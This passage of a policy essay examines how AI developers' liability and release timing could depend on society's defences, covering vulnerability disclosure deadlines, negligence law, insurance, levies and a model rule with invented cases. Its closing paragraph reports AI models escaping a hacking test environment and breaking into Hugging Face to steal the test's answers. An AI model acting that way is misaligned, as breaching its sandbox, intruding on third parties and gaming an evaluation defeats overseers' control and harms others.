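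Vendors also became faster. Schoen (2022) reports that they took an average of 67 days to fix flaws reported in 2019, but 52 days for those reported in 2021. These averages exclude unfixed flaws, but that probably matters little because only 25 of the 376 reported flaws were unfixed, including 14 that vendors had declined to fix. A change in which products the team studied could explain some of the improvement.

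It is harder to show that the deadline caused the gain. Google Project Zero points to one vendor that responded 40% faster over seven years and another that doubled the frequency of its security updates, but neither example has a comparison group. The team also accepts that some vendors fix the flaws it reports at the expense of flaws reported without a deadline, so part of the gain may come from leaving those other flaws unfixed. Mosk's figure for flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative is 28% fixed within 90 days. This fits that explanation, although the programme allows 120 days and the products and years differ from Project Zero's.

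A 30-day deadline will be much harder to meet. Among the vendors that Schoen lists separately, only Linux averaged less than 30 days, at 25. Microsoft averaged 83 and Apple 69. For the three open-source browsers with detailed records, programmers took about nine days to write a patch and make it public, and another 37 to ship it to users. During those 37 days, attackers could read the fix before most users could install it. AI can help programmers write patches, but to meet the new deadline, such vendors would mainly have to test and release updates faster.

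Project Zero used to argue that publishing a few unpatched flaws hardly helped attackers, because anyone skilled enough to turn one of its reports into a working attack could usually build a similar attack without it. The new policy undermines this argument. If attackers can derive an attack from a patch almost immediately, as Silvanovich assumes, they can presumably do the same with a detailed report. The case for publishing now depends more on how likely attackers were to find the flaw anyway, and on how much faster vendors work under the threat of publication.

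Attackers may not need the report. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Open-source projects leave many such clues because they often discuss and write their fixes in public. Madhavapeddy's remedy is also faster patching and release.

### Maintainers without staff

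Volunteers who maintain open-source software object that deadlines are set as if somebody were paid to meet them. In August 2025 a developer of the video software FFmpeg wrote that a continuous stream of security issues had helped delay its next release (Michael, 2025, *fuzzer and security issues*). The project had 17 open security flaws found by one automated testing service, and had begun to receive reports written entirely by AI.

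The dispute became public over a flaw that Google's AI tool Big Sleep found in FFmpeg's code for playing video from *Rebel Assault II*, a 1995 game. The maintainers called the finding "CVE slop" and asked whether trillion-dollar companies should search volunteers' code for flaws without supplying fixes, according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*. TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* reports that others, including Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard, defended publication. Project Zero says its researchers often suggest a patch themselves, which would answer part of the complaint if every finder did the same.

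Nick Wellnhofer, then the only maintainer of the widely used library libxml2, rejected both secrecy and deadlines. Wellnhofer was spending several unpaid hours a week on security reports, according to Socket's *libxml2 maintainer ends embargoed vulnerability reports*, and decided to make flaws public as soon as they were reported and fix them whenever someone had time. LWN reports that Wellnhofer also stepped down from a related project, libxslt, and thought it unlikely that anyone would maintain it again. *Security issues in libxslt*, a post on a developers' forum, asked for a new maintainer as disclosure deadlines for three flaws approached. Volunteers have since taken over libxml2, but Momjian's *libxml2 video about its abandonment* quotes their new security notice, in which they say they will work on the issues they want to.

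The numerical example shows why deadlines can fail when volunteers maintain the software. Suppose a volunteer bears none of the users' losses, so they always patch on day 180, when it takes the least effort. If the researcher waits for the patch, the total cost is $4.6 million. If the researcher publishes on day 90, the patch arrives no sooner and the cost rises to $11.8 million. Real volunteers care about their users, but they can't assign staff they don't have. Money or a finished patch would help such projects more than a deadline.

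### From one flaw to a model that finds thousands

A deadline gives defenders time to prepare but doesn't let them block a release. If a law allowed the release of a model that finds software flaws only once hospitals patched within a week, the slowest hospitals could delay it indefinitely, even unintentionally. A law that gave defenders access for a fixed period before release would limit the delay. A well-staffed vendor can fix many flaws in such a period. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release.

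Announcing the schedule early also helps. Vendors have almost 14 months to prepare for Project Zero's 30-day deadline. Anthropic's decision to wait for its own safeguards gave software companies no date to work towards.

However, an AI developer may not be the right party to choose the date. In the model by Arora and colleagues, a public body sets the deadline and counts the losses of everyone involved. Project Zero doesn't sell its reports, so it loses no sales by waiting. A developer loses revenue while it holds a model back, so it would tend to set too short a period.

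Releasing a model also exposes far more flaws at once. By July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 unpatched flaws in its whole history. Suppose a model could find 10,000 serious flaws, and vendors fixed 95.5% of them before its release, which is Project Zero's overall rate. Anyone with the model could then look for the other 450 from the day it was released. Project Zero can also give a vendor more time to fix one difficult flaw, but a developer can't easily release a model's ability to attack browsers while withholding its ability to attack processors.

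The threat of release also puts less pressure on each vendor. A Project Zero report identifies exactly what one company needs to fix, and everyone can later see whether it did. When a developer announces a model's release date, thousands of vendors learn that they probably have flaws somewhere, and each can hope that attackers will choose someone else. Hospitals that only install other people's patches have nothing specific to act on. A developer could restore some of the pressure by using the model to find flaws during the waiting period and sending each vendor reports on its own software, with deadlines. Anthropic does this for open-source projects, but maintainers' backlogs limit how much it can achieve.

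In biology, a deadline can work if someone can fix the flaw, as with the gaps that the Microsoft-led team found in DNA-screening software. But nobody can promise a vaccine for a virus that doesn't exist yet, so a fixed release date for an AI model that could help design such a virus might arrive with no protection in place.

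## Choose the legal instrument and draft the rule

A legislature that favours a waiting period must also decide what happens to a developer that releases too early, and who pays if an attack follows anyway. American negligence law already provides part of the answer. Suppose a developer knows that hospitals take three months to patch but still releases its flaw-finding model, and a gang then uses the model to attack a hospital.

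### Releasing a model when defences are known to be weak

No American court seems to have decided such a case. Ramakrishnan writes that in some misuse cases the real question is whether the developer took adequate care in releasing a non-defective model, given its capabilities and how likely people are to misuse it in the circumstances. Those circumstances could easily include slow patching.

The victims would first have to show that the developer owed them a duty. Some people in the industry think only companies that build specific applications should be liable, not the developer of the underlying model. Ramakrishnan calls this indefensible but accepts that courts may need to limit the duty so that fear of lawsuits doesn't suppress useful releases. A judge who thought liability would do the community too much harm could dismiss the case before a jury heard anything about patching. But in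 a 2008 case about anthrax, Florida's Supreme Court held that whoever keeps such material must take care that nobody steals it and uses it to kill. That precedent would help the victims of a stolen model more than the victims of a deliberate release.

Weil expects courts to examine a developer's safety practices but not its decision to release. Ramakrishnan disagrees. In 2014 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug maker's duty of care can require it to give a warning, give a stronger one, or keep the drug off the market. Lord Reid, a judge on what was then Britain's highest court, said similarly in a 1951 case about a woman hit by a cricket ball that if people could not play at a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. (The club won, because the chance of hitting a passer-by was tiny.) On this view, a jury could find that a careful developer would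 have waited for hospitals to patch.

If Ramakrishnan is right, negligence can cover the harmful release that earlier seemed to fall outside it, where a developer with good monitoring earns $12 million from a model that costs society $13 million. But this is unsettled, because courts sometimes refuse to hear a claim that merely making a product was negligent. A statute could settle it with one sentence requiring courts to consider whether the developer should have waited.

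Liability also depends on what the developer knew. Juries can award punitive damages for conscious disregard of a serious risk, so a developer that read the patching figures and ignored them faces greater liability than one that never looked. This gives developers a reason not to look. Ramakrishnan considers this a general defect of tort law, and a troubling one for AI because society depends on developers to discover the risks. The law can correct this by requiring every developer to check the state of defences before release and treating failure to check as negligence.

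Strong evidence of carelessness can also help victims prove causation. In a 1998 drug overdose case, a federal appeals court let the fact-finder infer causation when an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened. Victims of an attack on a slow-patching hospital could ask for the same inference, but they would still need some evidence that the gang used this model. That evidence is easier to get from a hosted service, which keeps logs, than from a downloaded copy, which may leave no trace with the developer. Ramakrishnan points out that this rewards the riskier form of release. Negligence law partly offsets the reward, because a jury can hold the choice of open weights against a developer that had no good reason for it.

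Product liability would help victims less than they might hope. It may not apply to model weights that a developer gives away without a commercial motive. Some courts also ask whether the product was as safe as its buyers expected, which makes it hard for victims of misuse to win. After the Oklahoma City bombing, a claim against a fertiliser maker failed partly because the victims couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. An AI tool that finds software flaws would pass the same test if it did what programmers expect.

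### What happens when the developer can't pay

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives better incentives than strict liability when the harm would bankrupt the developer. In one example from the article, a developer with $5 billion in assets chooses among three safety programmes to reduce the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe. The last two columns of the table below follow from those figures.

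| Safety programme | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Cost to the developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would prefer the $200 million programme. Under strict liability, the developer picks the $10 million one because it can never lose more than $5 billion. Under negligence, a developer that meets the court's standard owes nothing. If courts required the $50 million programme, the developer would buy it, since the $10 million one would cost it $60 million, counting the risk of bankruptcy.

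Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule would also give the developer a significant incentive to buy the $200 million programme. But a developer that cares only about money would rather be negligent, because moving from the cheapest programme to the best one costs another $190 million and removes at most $50 million of expected loss. Negligence does better than strict liability in this example, but still leaves the chance of catastrophe at five times the best level. In 2024 Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI. The 2026 article also calls for regulation in advance, partly because of losses like these.

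### What lawmakers and others have proposed

Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, have been negotiating a bill that would oblige developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. It would also let the government block a release it judged unsafe, and let the company challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would override state AI laws. A drafter should watch that clause closely, because negligence is state law, and a broad override could remove the liability that a federal rule was meant to build on.

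The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and had stopped making progress by the end of the month. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports Cruz saying that a committee could take up a bill only in the short session after the November election. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that AI bills are still waiting in committee as members prepare for the Congress that convenes in January.

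In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan produced a draft bill in June that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also extend, through fiscal year 2035, a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. This extension would help defenders because the law shields companies from some lawsuits when they share such information.

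Anthropic circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates thought this was too weak, and Anthropic promised to rewrite a clause that would override some state laws.

Outside Congress, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed in 2025 that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, should certify developers that volunteer for inspection. Certified firms would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has long argued that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and leave model development largely alone.

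None of these proposals, in the terms made public so far, makes a developer's liability or freedom to release depend on society's defences, but several leave room for it. A developer asked to prove that it took reasonable steps might have to explain why it released a tool that finds software flaws while hospitals were slow to patch theirs. Weak defences could also help the government show that a catastrophe was imminent. The findings in California's 2025 law on frontier AI refer to care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and slow patching increases those risks. A drafter could therefore make most of these bills take account of society's defences without rewriting them from scratch.

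### Seven instruments

| Instrument | What someone must measure | Who decides | Open weights | Insolvency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences as evidence of reasonable care | What the developer knew or could have learned before release | Judge and jury, after the harm | Covers them, but victims struggle to trace the attack | Victims go unpaid |
| Statutory multiplier | How often harm goes untraced, or whether the developer made required checks | Legislature sets it, courts apply it | Can make up for poor tracing | Adds nothing once the money runs out |
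| Conditional safe harbour | Defences and the developer's own conduct | Certifier | Protection may outlast the defences that justified it | Protected firms owe nothing anyway |
| Staged access with a deadline | Time elapsed, and whether attackers have an equivalent | Legislature or regulator | Delays posting, with no effect afterwards | Doesn't depend on the developer's wealth |
| Compulsory insurance | Expected claims | Insurers, above a legal minimum | Premium must cover copies nobody can recall | Pays up to the policy limit |
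| Pooled liability | Each developer's riskiness | Administrator, using a formula | Foreign developers may stay outside the pool | Rivals pay the rest |
| Levy that funds defences | Cost of protecting those at risk | Legislature or regulator | Regulator must collect before release | Developer pays before any harm |

Treating defences as evidence changes the law least. Courts already weigh the circumstances of a release, and a statute would only have to name patching and screening among them. This approach would not need an official index, though one would help. However, Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort case can take years or even decades to reach judgment, and that most claims settle before then. Developers could release many generations of models before a court explained what they must do when defences are weak.

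Raising the damages multiplier when defences are weak would be a mistake, because the right multiplier depends on how often victims can trace the harm. Ramakrishnan suggests instead that a developer found liable might pay more if it had failed to investigate or disclose the harm, or had hired no independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, it might also pay more for leaving out a precaution that a comparable developer used, and its directors might be personally liable. A legislature could add a failure to check defences to that list. The court would then only need to establish whether the developer had checked, which is much easier than estimating how many attacks went untraced.

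A safe harbour would appeal most to developers. In a defence-linked version of Ball's scheme, a certified firm would be protected only while defences were strong. But a patient harmed at the one clinic still slow to patch its software would lose any claim against the developer because other clinics had improved. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that obeying regulations is usually necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability in court, and they urge legislatures to be careful about changing this. A safer version would protect certified developers only from punitive damages, so victims could still recover their losses.

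Insurance could respond to defences without an official index. If weak defences raise expected claims from $5 million to $20 million a year, as in the earlier example, an insurer has to raise its premium by about $15 million. Cristian Trout, a researcher who has studied how governments insure nuclear power, proposed in 2024 that AI developers should bear strict but limited liability for catastrophes and be required to insure against it. For risks that private insurers won't cover, Trout suggested that the government act as insurer and charge fees according to risk. It would estimate the risk partly by surveying developers and rewarding careful and honest answers.

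The weakness is that no insurer has a long record of claims to use in pricing such disasters. Open weights make pricing even harder because downloaded copies can't be recalled, whereas an insurer can ask a developer that hosts its model to tighten its filters midway through the year.

A liability pool would make other developers pay the damages that a bankrupt developer can't. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) models this on the American funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. In the earlier example, a worm released with the help of a model does $20 billion of damage because hospitals have no offline backups, and the model's developer is worth $2 billion. Under ordinary liability, $18 billion goes unpaid, and no developer has a financial reason to care about backups. In a pool, the other developers owe the $18 billion. With strong defences,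 the damage would be $2 billion and they would owe nothing, so paying for backups might well be cheaper for them than sharing the $18 billion.

Spreading the loss could make each developer more careless. Friedman's main answer is that rivals pay only after the responsible firm has spent everything it has, though the scheme could allow exceptions where a bankruptcy would itself be dangerous. Rivals would also have a reason to watch one another. Dividing the bill is harder. Friedman suggests a formula based on things like computing power, model size and revenue. A small company that gives away a dangerous model might score low on all three, so the formula would also need to include how the developer releases its models, and perhaps how well its safeguards work.

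The levy makes developers pay for the defensive work their releases cause, which no liability rule does. In the earlier example of a release worth $7 million that cost society $9 million, the developer did not have to pay for the hospitals' $4 million of patching. A $4 million levy would stop that release. If the model were worth $12 million, the release would go ahead and the developer would pay for the patching. The money should go only to hospitals that install updates, so that it doesn't reward neglect. But a levy on developers is a poor substitute for public spending on defences that the country would need anyway, such as respirators.

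These comparisons favour combining several instruments. Evidence of weak defences should count in ordinary negligence cases, a time limit should govern access to the most dangerous capabilities, and insurance and a levy should provide money that a lawsuit may not. Pooling is worth adding if the largest developers can agree on the formula. The multiplier for weak defences and the full safe harbour are best left out.

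### When a rival has already released something similar

Some developers' policies already allow them to weaken their safeguards in response to events outside their control. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI had to conclude that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a similar exception because the company reasoned that it would then be adding little to the danger. If it used the exception, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

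These clauses measure marginal risk by what other developers have released. They don't account for whether hospitals have become better at patching. Each company also judges for itself whether the condition is met. A legal version should leave that judgment to a regulator, which could apply the three conditions borrowed from export controls.

The form of release matters too. A rival that offers a similar model only as a hosted service can still repair the filters or cut off criminals, so its release isn't a good reason to let another company post its own weights. If the rival's weights are already public, that is a much better reason, because nobody can withdraw them.

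### Choices in the drafting

A rule can use the state of defences on the day of release or on the day of the attack. Suppose hospitals took a week to patch their software when a developer released its model's weights, but had lost funding and took three months when an attack came a year later. Judging the developer by the later figure would punish it for something it could no longer do much about. The release date is fairer for open weights, provided the developer must also consider whether defences will last. A developer that hosts its model can respond if defences weaken, so its duty should change as they do. In both cases, the certifier should date and keep every measurement, since a lawsuit may come years later.

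The rule must also define whose defences count. A national average can hide the slowest clinics, so the rating should depend on the weakest critical sector that the capability threatens. The drawback is that one neglected sector can hold up a release that would help all the others. Capping the length of the delay limits that harm.

Neither developers nor hospitals should certify the defences. A public body could inspect a random sample of hospitals and send mock orders to DNA suppliers. Ramakrishnan notes that many outside experts who test AI models used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them and depend on them for access to the models. Inspectors of hospital software wouldn't depend on developers in this way, because they don't need access to the models. Paying inspectors from general taxation instead of developers' fees would avoid another conflict of interest.

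How often defences are measured should depend on how quickly they can change. Patching should be checked every few months, and a stockpile of respirators perhaps once a year. A serious attack should trigger an extra check. Between checks the rating should stay fixed, so that a developer planning a release knows which rating applies.

However good society's defences are, a developer should have a duty to test its model, use reasonable safeguards and protect the weights from theft. Strong defences might justify less monitoring, but they don't justify leaving out a filter that costs almost nothing. Meeting these duties shouldn't be enough to prove that the developer took reasonable care, because a particular release may be dangerous enough to require more.

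Finally, the drafters have to decide how long weak defences can delay a release. For software, a fixed limit makes sense, since vendors can improve defences a great deal in six months and rivals may soon have similar models. For biology, a fixed limit could expire before there is a vaccine or enough respirators, so the rule could allow extensions but make the government justify each one. A ban on posting model weights might also face a free-speech challenge in the United States, where courts have treated source code as protected speech in some cases but have not decided whether weights count. A short delay with a judge involved should be easier to defend than an indefinite one.

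### A model rule

The rule below puts these choices together. All its numbers are illustrative.

1. This rule covers any model that is much better than freely available tools at exploiting serious software flaws, or at helping someone make or alter a dangerous virus.
2. Before any release, the developer must test the model, install reasonable safeguards, secure the weights and check the latest defence rating. These duties apply whatever the rating.
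3. A public certifier rates defences against software attacks every three months and against biological attacks every year. The rating is strong only if every critical sector at risk meets every published minimum. One failure makes it weak, and two passes in a row make it strong again.
4. While the rating is weak, the developer may give the model only to approved defenders. It may offer a hosted version to the public if the certifier finds that the safeguards block the dangerous capability. Nobody may post weights unless the certifier also expects the rating to stay strong for two years.
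5. The limits in clause 4 end after 180 days, or earlier if attackers can obtain and afford an equivalent model. For biological capabilities, a court may extend them by 180 days at a time if the certifier proves that release would add serious risk.
6. In a negligence case, the court must consider the rating at release and, for a hosted model, later ratings. It may find that the developer should have waited, even if clause 5 allowed the release. A weak or strong rating does not change the amount of a victim's damages, but the victim's own carelessness may.
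7. The developer must carry $1 billion of insurance for each covered model and pay a levy while the rating is weak. A body separate from the certifier spends the levy on the sectors that failed.

### A hosted model that finds flaws

The case and numbers here are invented for illustration. On 1 March, a developer finishes a model that finds software flaws. To meet the minimum standard for software defences, each critical sector must install urgent patches on 95% of its systems within 14 days. Banks take five days, power companies 12 and hospitals 90, so software defences are rated weak. The developer immediately gives the model to approved defenders and starts paying a levy of $500,000 a month, which funds automatic updates in hospitals.

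The developer also wants to sell a hosted version with filters. The certifier tries 50 attacks on it and four succeed, so the public has to wait. By the end of May, the developer has improved the filters and all 50 attacks fail. The developer opens the hosted version to everyone on 1 June. If the filters had not improved, the limit would still have ended on 28 August, 180 days after the model was ready, but clause 2 would have continued to require reasonable safeguards.

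In July a criminal finds a way past the filters and attacks a hospital that has not patched its systems. The attack destroys $8 million of equipment and injures a patient, whose loss is $1 million. Closer monitoring would have cost the developer $200,000 and halved the chance of the attack, which was 10% with weak defences. Monitoring would therefore have prevented $450,000 of expected harm, so the court finds the developer negligent for leaving it out. The jury blames the hospital for half of its own loss, so the hospital recovers $4 million. The patient recovers the full $1 million, which the court divides between the developer and the hospital.

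If every sector had met the minimum, the chance of the attack might have been 2%. The monitoring would then have prevented only $90,000 of expected harm, so the developer would not have been negligent for omitting it. The patient would have had to recover everything from the hospital. Clause 6 protects the amount of a victim's damages, but it can't guarantee that the developer owes them. A legislature that found this unacceptable could use part of the levy to compensate such patients without proof of fault.

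### An open-weight model for biology

In the second invented case, also with illustrative numbers, a company worth $300 million wants to post the weights of a model that can help someone alter a virus. The rule sets three minimums. DNA suppliers must refuse 95% of mock dangerous orders, laboratories must detect a simulated outbreak within ten days, and hospitals must hold eight weeks' supply of respirators. The certifier finds that suppliers refuse 97% and laboratories need nine days, but hospitals have enough respirators for only three weeks. Because hospitals miss their minimum, the certifier rates the defences as weak. An average of the three results might have hidden the shortage.

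The company may let approved laboratories use a hosted version while it waits. After 180 days the certifier asks a court for an extension. Hospitals now have five weeks of respirators, and the best downloadable model completes 40% of the dangerous test tasks, compared with 75% for the company's model. The court agrees that posting the weights would add serious risk and extends the limit.

On day 300 a foreign developer posts a model that completes 74% of the tasks and runs on equipment a small laboratory can afford. The limit ends, although hospitals still have only a six-week supply of respirators. The company must still meet clause 2, for example by removing the most dangerous material from the training data and testing whether users can easily undo its safeguards.

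Even then, a lack of insurance may stop the release. A company worth $300 million might find no insurer willing to sell it $1 billion of cover for copies it can't recall. That would be hard on a small developer whose model adds little to the risk, so the legislature might offer public insurance at a price based on marginal risk.

If someone used the model to cause a $500 billion pandemic, the insurance would cover 0.2% of the loss, and victims might never learn whose model the attacker had used. For this release, most of the rule's benefit would come before anyone was hurt, from keeping the weights private for 300 days and helping to pay for three more weeks of respirators.

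## Test the rule for perverse incentives

In the two invented cases, nobody changed their behaviour to exploit the model rule. Real hospitals, developers and governments would look for ways to save money or gain an advantage under it, and some of those ways would make people less safe.

### Would hospitals take less care?

Hospitals that expect compensation might neglect to patch their software. The same moral hazard occurs in insurance, because insurers can't see exactly how careful their customers are. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a 2004 study of car insurance that found strong evidence of moral hazard, and adds that insurers sometimes fail to curb it.

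A recent British policy gives more hopeful evidence. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most customers whom criminals trick into sending them money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, the PSR, found no evidence that customers had become reckless, which the PSR says some people had predicted. The value of these scams was about 21% lower in the policy's first year than in 2023.

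This is only weak evidence that customers stayed careful. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value because of carelessness, but they told the evaluators that the exception for carelessness was hard to use. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew that the policy existed, so most could not have been relying on its refunds. A hospital's lawyers, by contrast, would know what a developer might owe. The banks' trade group, UK Finance, also objects that the evaluation under-counts scams that victims report late, such as romance and investment scams.

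Some of the fraud may also have moved to international payments, which the policy doesn't cover. Losses from scams involving these payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the model rule improved defences only in the sectors it rated, attackers might similarly turn to unrated ones, such as schools or small shops.

Under the model rule, a weak rating doesn't increase a hospital's damages, and a careless hospital recovers less. That removes most of the moral hazard in court, but the levy restores some. Clause 7 directs the levy to sectors that failed, so a hospital group about to pay $4 million for automatic updates might wait for developers to pay. A better clause would provide a fixed sum for every system that meets the standard, including systems that hospitals had already improved at their own expense. This would cost more, and a poor clinic might still be unable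 to pay for the work in advance.

### When a weak rating suits someone

One failing sector is enough to make the rating weak, so whoever controls that sector's defences has some power over releases. A government that wanted to keep a biology model off the market could let its stock of respirators run down. A company that sells both hospital software and AI models could delay its software updates to hold back a rival's AI model until its own was ready.

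Nobody has had the chance to try this, but governments do sometimes block AI models abruptly. In *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity?* (Tews, 2026), the policy consultant Evan Swarztrauber describes one such case. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the American Commerce Department issued export controls that led Anthropic to disable the model worldwide. The government reversed the decision after 18 days. It had acted openly, so people could criticise the decision, whereas a government could blame an empty storeroom on a tight budget.

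For software, the 180-day limit stops anyone from blocking a release indefinitely, though a competitor could still benefit from a six-month delay. For biology, a court can keep extending the limit. It could refuse an extension if the government had done nothing about the missing respirators, but the public would then face a dangerous model because of the government's neglect. It would be better to grant the extension and make the government pay the developer's levy in the meantime, although the levy might be too small to make a rich government act.

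The levy also gives the body that spends it a reason to prefer weak defences, because its income stops once defences are rated strong. Charging each developer a fixed total would solve this, but developers would then save nothing on the levy by helping to improve defences.

### Inspectors who want repeat business

A developer with millions of dollars at stake would like the defences to be rated strong, and a hospital might like to look better defended than it is. If either could choose the inspectors, the ratings would probably be too favourable.

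In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2012), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The experiment covered 473 plants, about half of which kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent another team, unannounced, to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

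Audits by firms the plants had chosen were 29 percentage points more likely than the repeat measurements to show pollution within the legal limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, and the plants under it polluted less. The same auditors reported more accurately under the new system, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. Gujarat's regulator then began changing its rules to make audits independent, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes.

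These results support random inspections and public funding. The model rule should also require unannounced repeat checks. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show precisely how much each contributed.

Even honest inspectors can measure the wrong thing. The Gujarat plants reduced water pollution only where readings were high enough to make a costly penalty likely. Developers would similarly tend to fund whatever improved the rating. Suppose a hospital group has 1,000 systems and patches 900 of them within 14 days, so it misses the 95% minimum. It could reach the minimum by removing 53 old, unpatched machines from its official inventory while leaving them connected to its network, because 900 out of 947 is just over 95%.

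To catch this, inspectors should search the network themselves instead of relying on the hospital's list. They should also test things the rating doesn't yet count, such as whether staff can restore patient records from backups. It would be unfair to delay a release because hospitals failed a test nobody had announced, so the certifier should use those results to set future minimums. Until those took effect, hospitals could still spend a year or so neglecting whatever the current minimums left out.

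### Letting others pay or go first

A strong rating benefits every developer, whoever paid for the improvement. Suppose a strong rating would be worth $3 million to each of five developers, and updating the hospitals would cost $6 million. The updates would be worth $15 million to the group, but no developer would pay $6 million alone for a $3 million benefit. The levy addresses this free-riding by making every developer with a covered model contribute.

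A developer can still avoid the levy by finishing its model after another developer has paid. If the first developer pays $500,000 a month for six months and the hospitals then pass, a second developer whose model is ready in the seventh month pays nothing. The law could charge the second developer half of that $3 million and credit it to the first. A foreign developer that posted its weights online and had no business in the country would probably still pay nothing.

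Clause 5 gives developers another reason to wait, because it ends the limits once attackers can get an equivalent model. Waiting has some benefit, since defenders gain time if every developer waits for another to go first. But a series of slightly more capable models could add up to a large increase in risk. Suppose the best available model completes 40% of a set of dangerous tasks, and regulators treat a new model as equivalent if it scores no more than five percentage points higher. If each developer in turn releases a model that scores five points higher than the last, the seventh will score 75%, nearly double the original score.

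Regulators could treat models as equivalent only if the difference was too small to measure reliably. They could also assess several planned releases together. Neither measure would help once a developer beyond the law's reach had posted the 75% model, and the limit should end then. A developer that let its own model leak should stay bound by the limit after it ends for rivals, so that no developer gains from poor security.

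### Releasing early to avoid a bad rating

Suppose defences are rated strong in March, but hospitals have fallen behind and will probably fail the inspection in April. A developer that planned to post its model's weights in June could post them in March instead, while the rating is still strong, with three months less testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers who delay a release for more tests already risk losing customers to less cautious rivals. The prospect of a worse rating would add to the pressure to release early, and nobody could recall the weights if the tests had missed something.

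The law could require 100 days' notice before anyone posts the weights of a covered model. Software ratings come every three months, so at least one would arrive during the notice period. Biological ratings are yearly, so the certifier would need to do an extra check. Hosted models need less notice, because their developers' duties change with later ratings. Developers could still rush to release models before the law takes effect, unless the legislature applies it from the day it is announced.

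### Research that becomes evidence

A developer's own research into how criminals might use its model can help victims prove that it was careless. Plaintiffs have already used the social media company Meta's own research against it in this way. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled users about safety, and the court ordered it to pay $375 million, according to Northeastern Global News. In the same week, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman's mental health.

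Tech Defused reports that the two cases against Meta centred on its internal research, and that a former executive who testified in both said the company's researchers seemed to have less freedom than before. In August a former Meta researcher told a Tennessee jury that the company had suppressed findings (Yuan 2026, *Former researcher accuses Meta of suppressing findings, Tennessee jury hears*). Lawsuits are probably not the only cause of any retreat from research. The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* traces the concern to a whistleblower's leak in 2021, so companies may fear bad publicity as much as damages.

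The evidence from cybersecurity is more direct. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how lawyers try to keep information about breaches confidential. Some of the lawyers interviewed for the paper said they tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses, according to the FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. A hospital would have a similar motive under the model rule, because if it records that patches take 90 days, a developer can use the record to reduce the hospital's compensation.

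One remedy is to protect some information from use in court. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) describes a proposal by researchers to keep a company's response to an attack confidential while leaving its earlier security measures open to scrutiny. After an attack on a hospital, victims could still find out whether it had patched its software, but its staff could investigate without worrying that their emails would be used in court.

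The 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats offers another kind of protection. In the interview with Tews, Swarztrauber describes how a sceptic might object to it after companies have neglected security for years: "As long as I go to confession, I can keep sinning." A narrower protection would answer most of that objection. If a developer or hospital promptly reported a weakness to the certifier, victims could not use the report in court, but they could still prove the weakness by other means. If the developer or hospital had kept no records, the court could assume the worst about its precautions. Lawyers might still encourage staff to write vague reports, and small clinics would need help with keeping records.

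### When safeguards block the victim

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability with many of their usual refusals removed. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

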